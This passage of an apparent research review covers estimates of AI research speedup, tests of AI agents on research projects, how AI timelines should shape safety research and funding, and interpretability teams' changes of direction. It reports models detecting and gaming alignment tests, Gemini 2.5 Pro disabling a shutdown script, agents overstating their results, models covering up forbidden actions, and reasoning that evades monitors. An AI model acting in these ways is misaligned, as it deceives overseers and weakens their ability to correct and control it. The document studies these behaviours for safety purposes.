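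The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Suppose that Anthropic used to double its research staff every year just to keep progress steady, and that algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives an initial labour speedup of 6.25 times. If the staff still only doubles each year, AI has to supply the rest of the growth in labour, so the speedup must reach about 10.5 times after six months. These numbers are illustrative, but Cotra also arrives at roughly 10, while stressing that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

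Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. They would think, read and type ten times as fast, but their experiments would not run any faster. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team loses time to coordination. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

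Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. This is only weak support for her estimate, because people often exaggerate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, framing and vague questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had described even a fourfold speedup as very unlikely that spring.

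### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark estimate gives about the same figure.) This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

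Cotra's formulas help explain the surprise. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers about twice as fast. Under the formulas, even if AI had doubled the speed of all research labour, algorithms would have improved only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues have several hypotheses about what their model got wrong but have not settled on one.

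All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They used several simple methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

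| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

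The first four methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so they could be too cautious. The last method includes it, but if fewer than 4% of a model's runs match reality, the model may be wrong in some basic way, and discarding the rest does not fix it. The February date also moves later if the runs must match a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

The methods are not independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the new forecast. If the true speedup were 1.3 instead of 2, several of these dates would all move later.

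### Anthropic's own measures

The automation figures in the table come from an index that Anthropic introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

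The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled records of about 15,000 tasks in model development from July 2026, using work logs, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
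4. A separate Claude model rated the automation from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it needs no people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

The scale comes from a list of more than sixty research tasks that Epoch AI published as a first attempt to track automation in detail.

Claude rated its own contribution, so the ratings may be biased, though a consistent bias would affect the growth less than the level. The cut-off between two ratings could also exaggerate the growth. If many tasks were just below "led by AI" in February, a small improvement in the model would have moved them all past the cut-off at about the same time.

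The 26% figure also provides a check on Cotra's estimate. If it means that Claude now instantly does what used to take 26% of the time, that alone would make the work only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, people and AI would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before. That is possible, since AI helps with most of that work, but the 26% could explain only a small part of a tenfold speedup.

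Anthropic's earlier measures mostly concern code. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and found that each implied researchers' output had at least doubled. For instance, if a formula like Cotra's gave equal weight to coding and the rest of the job, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much research. But Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some METR colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

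### Research projects that agents failed

AI agents look much less impressive when tested on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers by human researchers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

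The authors rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, and some of their early ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and gave up. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

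Both agents finished hours early, so lack of time does not explain their failures. They also spent less than half their budget for AI models. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers identified many of the problems that the authors later found, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments.

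The study used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so they had a known position to defend. The researchers acknowledge these limitations and recruited collaborators with other views.

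Epoch AI's test uses a numerical score instead of reviewers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully match it.

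This is a demanding test because the human method had already proved successful. Many ideas for training methods turn out to be worthless, and nobody publishes those, so an agent that failed to match this method might still be as good as an ordinary researcher in an ordinary month. The false claims of success are still a problem, because someone has to check them.

### Whether both sets of findings can be true

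AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. In Anthropic's measurements, Claude collaborates on most research but runs none of it autonomously, so people can supply the judgement that the agents lacked in these tests. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. A company can improve its models on those tasks partly by trying many changes and keeping the ones that raise a score. This work is mostly engineering, which Kirgis and colleagues found that agents handle well.

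The companies also have better models than those tested. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Hong's November tests even the newest public models did not meet Epoch's standard for its own employees.

The findings are harder to reconcile if AI has really made researchers ten times as fast. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the speedup when AI accelerates only part of a job:

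speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that part. If judgement takes 20% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else a hundred times as fast, the researcher works just under five times as fast. A tenfold speedup is possible only if judgement originally took no more than about a tenth of the time, or if AI speeds up judgement too.

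A tenth of a researcher's time might be enough for choosing questions. If choosing an experiment takes an afternoon and programming it takes a month, the choice takes only about 2% of the time. Checking results takes much longer, especially when AI agents exaggerate their successes, though AI can help with checking too.

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile near the bottom of METR's range. If overall progress were 1.3 times as fast and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, algorithms would be improving about 1.5 times as fast and researchers would be working only a little more than twice as fast. An AI that assists well but has poor judgement could plausibly speed researchers up that much. Near the top of the range, AI would almost certainly have to be helping with judgement too, and the failures of the tested agents would be weak evidence about the systems that AI companies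 use internally.

### What would show a bottleneck

In their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues argue that poor judgement may not be the last obstacle. The next could be a shortage of computing power, a shortage of data from real-world experiments, or something nobody has noticed because it isn't slowing progress yet. For example, companies did not know how important good training environments for reinforcement learning would be until they needed them.

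Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI consider the data behind both sides of this debate less reliable than most people realise, and recommend experiments as the best way to improve it. For example, a company could randomly give some research teams twice the usual computing power for several months. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, those teams should make discoveries about 41% faster. If experiments have three times the weight of labour, the gain should be about 68%. The result would help show which row of the labour table is closest to the truth, although discoveries are hard to measure and teams borrow one another's ideas.

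Figures that companies already collect could also help identify a bottleneck. If AI kept making researchers faster while the capabilities index rose at the same rate, something other than labour would be limiting progress, or ideas would be getting harder to find about as fast as AI was adding labour. If Claude's share of the work stopped rising, the remaining tasks would be those where people were still essential. Given how the agents failed, these would probably include choosing research directions and interpreting unexpected results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, which should show whether judgement is improving along with engineering.

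Most of these measurements depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

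## How timelines should affect research priorities in theory

A research project can be very useful if advanced AI arrives late and almost worthless if it arrives early. To choose between projects, a researcher has to combine a forecast with a judgement about how each project would do on each timeline:

value of a project = sum over all periods of (probability × leverage × payoff)

- Probability is the chance that the milestone arrives in that period.
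- Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if it arrives then, whatever the project.
- Payoff is how useful this particular project would be if it arrives then.

Suppose a safety team is choosing between ready-to-use safety work, such as better tools for monitoring today's AI agents, and foundational theory, such as a mathematical account of what it means for an AI system to have a goal. The milestone in this example is AI that can do AI research without people, and the numbers are invented.

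| Milestone arrives | Leverage | Payoff of ready-to-use work | Payoff of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2029 to 2035 | 1.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Later | 0.8 | 3 | 12 |

If the team gives the three periods probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, ready-to-use work is worth (0.5 × 1 × 10) + (0.3 × 1.5 × 6) + (0.2 × 0.8 × 3), or 8.18, and theory is worth 6.02. With probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, theory is worth 8.84 and ready-to-use work is worth 6.56.

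The team can often make this choice without a precise forecast. If the two later periods keep the 3:2 ratio of the first forecast, the better project changes when the chance of arrival before 2029 crosses about 34%. Disagreements about that chance affect the choice only if they span this threshold. Researchers who put it at 30% and 40% should choose different projects, while those who put it at 45% and 70% should choose the same one despite disagreeing more.

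A whole field should usually do both theory and ready-to-use work, because each extra team on the same problem adds less than the one before. Under the first forecast, a second team should work on theory if its contribution to ready-to-use work would be less than 74% of the first team's.

### Why early timelines may deserve extra weight

If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each person's contribution will matter more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns this into a formula. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. If the field will do 1,000 researcher-years of work before AI arrives, an extra researcher-year is then worth ten times as much as it would be if the field were going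 to do 10,000.

value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = (p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

Here 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI, p is probability, n is the relevance of today's work, and r is the total work the problem would receive before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that AI was between four and five times as likely to arrive in 20 to 70 years as within 20 years, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that the problem would get ten times as much work if AI came late. By these estimates, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable.

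The result reverses if research attracts more researchers. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date, and aiming at late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as aiming at early AI. He expects the truth to lie between the two models. His colleagues' estimates of how much more work late AI would get ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, which is wide enough to change the first model's result too.

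It is also easier to do useful work on a problem that is close. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls the difficulty of seeing distant problems "nearsightedness". He thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades too early, because people could easily pick the wrong problem. AI researchers at the time expected human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, so Ord recommended building the field first and leaving most of the specific research until later. The same reasoning favours specific research now if human-level AI is only a few years away.

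*Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post about leverage, shows how much these arguments can change a decision. It starts with Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. It then multiplies the early probability by three, divides the late one by three, and rescales the total to 100%. This raises the early share from 15% to 44% and lowers the late share from 40% to 13%.

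Suppose someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Before adjusting for leverage, the degree is slightly better than starting work at once, at 63 (1.4 × 45) to 60 (15 + 45), but after the adjustment it is worse, at 60 to 87. The leverage multipliers, 3 and 1/3, come from a funder's internal survey on a slightly different question, and according to the post, they could be totally wrong. But if the safety team used them, it would choose ready-to-use work even under the later forecast, by 8.8 to 5.4, so a guess about leverage can matter as much as the forecast.

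### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues against giving early timelines extra weight. It compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for fully automated AI research.

A later date gives people who work on AI safety more time to gather money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and many of the people, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow to between two and six times their present size. AI progress would probably also be slower after automation, leaving more time to put AI systems to work on safety. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to notice the problem, as in the neglectedness argument.

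Forethought adds a consideration that most people had left out. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would be better:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

Two researchers separately estimated the value of that future by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on things having gone well in the rows above.

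| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controlling almost everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough powerful people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Society reflecting well and reaching fair compromises | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Value of the future (best possible = 1) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

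Both researchers value the future most if automation comes in 2035. One estimates that it would be worth 29% more than if automation came in 2027, and the other estimates 54% more. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk in that case by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. They should also consider how likely each date is.

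The estimates are fragile, and the researchers say that on a different day they might have rated 2027 highest. The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, though this doesn't change the order. The low values for 2045 come mainly from political assumptions, especially that China is more likely to lead by then and that a Chinese lead is much more likely to put a handful of people in charge. The researchers put more weight on the general point that the value of the future belongs in the calculation.

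They conclude that leverage depends on who is doing the work and what they want to achieve. Experienced researchers who can start reducing takeover risk now should probably focus on short timelines, because skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should aim closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, should tentatively aim for 2045, because their work only matters if AI doesn't take over, and the researchers think takeover is less likely on long timelines. The safety team's leverage figures, which peak between 2029 and 2035, would suit a funder better than an experienced researcher.

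### Unfinished theory as a guide for AI researchers

The example assumes that theory is nearly useless if AI arrives before the theory is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) disputes this. It argues that if AI systems can soon do research, they could continue work that people could not finish in time. People would have to tell these systems what to work on, and could give better instructions about a field they already partly understood. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which ideas are promising. Nesov is writing about subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems).

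If this raises theory's early payoff from 1 to 6, theory has the higher expected payoff under the first set of probabilities, 8.52 to 8.18. To come out ahead, theory needs an early payoff of at least 5.3, which is 44% of its payoff with plenty of time. So Nesov has to show that an unfinished theory keeps nearly half its value, which is a much stronger claim than that it is better than nothing.

Charbel-Raphaël, who commented on Nesov's post, thinks short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. In the example, that would reduce theory's early payoff to 1.2, and theory would clearly lose. Theory also takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from policy work, and a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Theorists have an obvious motive to believe that their work still matters, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

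Someone also has to assign this work to the AI systems. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that the leaders of AI companies may decide what their automated researchers do, in which case theorists need to convince those leaders in advance. John Wentworth replied that several companies sell access to nearly their best models, so outside researchers can use those. Others objected that companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves or stop selling their best models. If progress speeds up, a model three months behind the best could be far weaker. This worry has some basis, since Anthropic already has better models than it sells, but a theorist may not need the best model or much computing power.

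Relying on AI systems for safety theory would be dangerous if nobody could tell whether their work was sound. A computer can check the proofs in a theory of goals, but the theory's definitions must also capture what people care about, which no proof checker can confirm. Nesov's argument therefore applies more strongly to theorists who spend the next few years making the questions precise than to those who spend them proving theorems that AI could soon prove in an afternoon.

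The value of a human head start also depends on how fast AI can do the same work. Suppose a theory needs ten steps, each building on the last, and a person takes a year over each step while an AI takes a week. Three years of human work would then save the AI three weeks, which is a small gain unless the important decisions come within those weeks. Running more copies of the AI might not shorten the work much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may duplicate each other's work, and a second copy of the same idea is worth almost nothing. A human head start is therefore more useful when a theory is harder to divide among many AI workers.

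*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people can't always leave the challenges of advanced AI for later AI systems to solve. This supports starting some work early, but it isn't a specific reason to prioritize theory. Institutions and agreements between governments may need an early start more than theory does, because they depend on people, whose thinking won't speed up along with AI's.

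### How fast funders should spend

Unlike a researcher's time, money can be saved and invested. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021), Michael Dickens tested whether short timelines are a reason to spend faster. In his model, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If AGI arrives before they have funded enough research, everyone dies; otherwise, they can spend the rest of their money on other good things.

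If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan in the model is for donors to spend up to about 3% of their money each year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for fifty years. Shorter timelines therefore justify faster spending in the model, but even a ten-year timeline doesn't justify spending everything at once.

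Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model and reached much higher figures. They look for the spending plan that maximises

sum over all years t of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt)

- p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t.
- Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given how prepared people are by then.
- d is a discount of 2% a year, mostly for the risk that some other catastrophe comes first.

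This is close to the safety team's rule, except that the payoff depends on how much the funder has spent. Money buys research and influence over AI developers, with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research. Influence loses half its value in less than three years. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last preparations achieve little, while those in between achieve much more.

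The table shows roughly how much of their money funders should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, because there is no time to save, but if AGI is far away it is a reason to save until there is enough money to reach the point where additional spending helps most.

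Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats other people's research. If universities and governments are going to solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also has about 40 adjustable numbers, some of which Cook estimated after about five minutes' thought. One reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it odd that the heaviest spending always comes after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this discredits the model. Spending that late can make sense if the money grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls.

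Saved money can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer based their starting budget on the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement. Sam Bankman-Fried held more than half of that wealth, and his company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published.

Many donors now hold shares in AI companies, which makes it harder to decide when to spend. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could expect investments to grow by 10 to 100 times. They argue that donors don't need to spend everything before AGI arrives, and should spend most of their money while AI is rapidly improving itself, when the money could buy a great deal of AI labour. Short timelines therefore give these donors a reason to spend soon, because they have less time to act, and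 a reason to wait, because their investments may grow faster.

According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30–50%, largely because other donors own AI shares too. A billion dollars might be half of all the funding in one year. If the donor waits until it has grown to ten billion, other donors' shares will also have risen, and the ten billion might be 1% of a trillion dollars in total funding. New organisations also need years to learn how to spend large sums, and people may have less influence over events once AI is doing most of the work.

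Donors who wait may learn what works, though. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* gives an invented example in which $1 for a project today does as much good as $1.70 for the same project next year. But by then the donor may have found a better project, so $1.40 that they can spend on anything would do as much good as $1 today. In that case, they should wait only if they expect their investments to grow by more than 40%. Others replied that donors learn mostly by funding things and seeing what happens. At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving, has decided to hurry. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it made most of its grants of more than $20 million against global catastrophes in a single year.

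### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks most people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. Experts disagree so much, he argues, that a narrow range would mean assuming many equally well-informed people are wrong.

Such a wide range of possible dates doesn't allow a minister to pick whichever one is convenient. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because it probably won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since it may come only when AI is already transforming the world. He thinks governments and universities should do much more to prepare for early AI. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be relying too heavily on AI arriving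 early, instead of preparing for the possibility that it will.

Many valuable projects take five years or more, including founding a research field, training students and writing a book. Ord gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs about five years to have much effect keeps 80% of its expected value. He had once thought it was too late to write another book. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for timelines.

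The 80% figure gives early and late arrival equal weight. If work on early timelines does three times as much good, as *Timelines to what?* assumes, the 20% chance of early arrival has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the 80% chance of later arrival has a weight of 0.8. A book that misses the early cases then keeps 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 57%, of the value it would have if it were ready in time for all of them. Ord accepts that neglectedness can matter more than the risk of being too late. The book could still be worth writing, since a person's best option is often several times better than their next best.

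Long timelines also change which short-term plans make sense, because other people may be running the leading companies and governments by the time AI arrives. Ord therefore advises against tying every plan to today's leaders and against giving up important principles to please them. He also warns people not to make predictions that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

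### Policies that depend on timelines and policies that don't

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to government policy. People often argue for preparing early because too little preparation could be disastrous, while too much would only waste some money. Sarma and colleagues think this understates the harm of overreacting. Badly designed rules could protect large companies from competition, delay defensive uses of AI, and discourage research whose absence nobody would notice. Taken far enough, the argument for preparing early could justify almost any spending on safety.

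One recommendation is that governments start with policies that are useful on every timeline. They need staff who understand AI, the ability to test new systems, and ways to coordinate with other countries, whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend on the timeline, since strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it is short, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is long. Governments that adopt such policies should state which timeline they are assuming, so that they know when to reconsider.

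| Policy area | When to act | Exception or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | When tests show a dangerous capability, before the model is on sale | Governments need access to unreleased models, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines |
| Research and innovation | Continuously | Stopping and restarting wastes money, because skills and computing facilities take years to build |
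| Jobs and training | When job losses or changes in wages and productivity appear | Governments must set up benefits and training programmes in advance, in case job losses come suddenly |

Sarma and colleagues also propose events that should make governments reconsider plans based on long timelines. One is AI that completes several-week software projects without help, and another is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If time horizons keep growing at their latest pace, AI will reach three-week tasks in about six months.

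Whether AI has already automated half of AI research depends on the definition. According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research but helped with nearly all of it. A government that had adopted the 50% trigger without defining "substantially automated" could now argue either that the trigger had been met or that it hadn't.

Sarma and colleagues anticipate this problem and advise against automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and many other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. They prefer regular reviews of several indicators, including research automation and effects on productivity. Reviews are more flexible, but they make it easier for a government to put off a decision. The government could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance who will measure each indicator and how soon officials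 must respond to a large change.

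## How research agendas have changed in practice

Research groups that change direction sometimes publish their reasons, but rarely a calculation, and those reasons don't always show how much timelines mattered. A group that expects advanced AI soon might drop a long project because the project wouldn't finish in time, or because it was going badly. One test is whether the group would have made the same choice if it had expected advanced AI to arrive twenty years later.

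The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic study how AI models work internally. Both had practised mechanistic interpretability, an ambitious approach that tries to reverse-engineer a model by finding the parts that do recognisable jobs and working out how they combine. Google DeepMind's team announced a change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's did so a year later.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

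Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for a complete account of how a network works. As the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes, researchers now choose a problem that matters for making AGI go well, find a task on today's models that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

In the main example, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with suspecting a test. When they subtracted this pattern during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that a simple method had worked better than complex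 ones, without anyone understanding the whole model.

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on one of the complex methods, the sparse autoencoder. This is a model that researchers train to describe another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which they hope will have recognisable meanings. The team mostly measured progress by how closely this description matched the original activity. The match improved, but nobody knew how close it had to be for the features to be useful.

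The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. But the team gave them lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

Newer models also gave the team more to study, because they sometimes scheme or resist being switched off. Most existing techniques work poorly on these models' long chains of reasoning. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that shutdown did, it always complied.

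The team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would be useful within that time, partly because it considers those early scenarios "the most important possibilities to influence". This is the leverage argument for giving early timelines extra weight. But the team adds that it would want quick feedback from experiments even if AGI were twenty years away. By its own account, longer timelines would have made the change less urgent but would not have changed much of its approach.

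Two other facts suggest that timelines were not the main cause. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later during 2025, while the team was changing course. Some researchers had also rejected mechanistic interpretability long before then. One commenter on the post had left it out of a 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because of doubts about the approach.

### Anthropic's change a year later

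Anthropic's interpretability team used to put most of its effort into a long-term attempt to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

A complete explanation had proved difficult, and the team had more pressing problems. Anthropic's models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and researchers needed to find out why. Reading what a model writes is also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder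 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the model. One copy turns a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

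The training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers, so a description may still be false. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up | Complete reverse engineering as the main goal, and much of its work on sparse autoencoders | Complete explanation of models' mechanisms as the main goal |
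| Took up | Safety problems that researchers can test on current models | Monitoring thoughts that models don't write down, finding the causes of bad behaviour, and basic science of how models think and generalise |
| Progress on the old goal | Disappointing | Difficult |
| Present-day reasons | Current models behave in ways worth studying | Current models have caused real incidents and are getting harder to monitor |
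| When work should pay off | Within about ten years, preferably two to five | Mostly within 18 months |

Anthropic's window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028. A team that accepted Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might choose much the same window. But a company whose models already attack other people's computers would need this work even if automated researchers were decades away. More capable models have shortened people's timelines and created the problems the team now works on, so shorter timelines and work on these problems would appear together even if neither caused the other.

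The change was also too gradual to be a response to any one forecast. Lindsey says it happened over the past year, and his team had done the Sonnet 4.5 work in 2025. Other safety goals at Anthropic already had short deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal, set in February and due by 1 January 2027, to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic met the goal in October.

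### Reasons to keep trying to explain models fully

Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on it. The entry lists Google DeepMind's post among the critiques of the field, so the estimate came after the post.

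Some of these researchers now think they were too pessimistic. The main obstacle had seemed to be that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated ones into the same neurons. If so, researchers have to use tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts before they can study the network.

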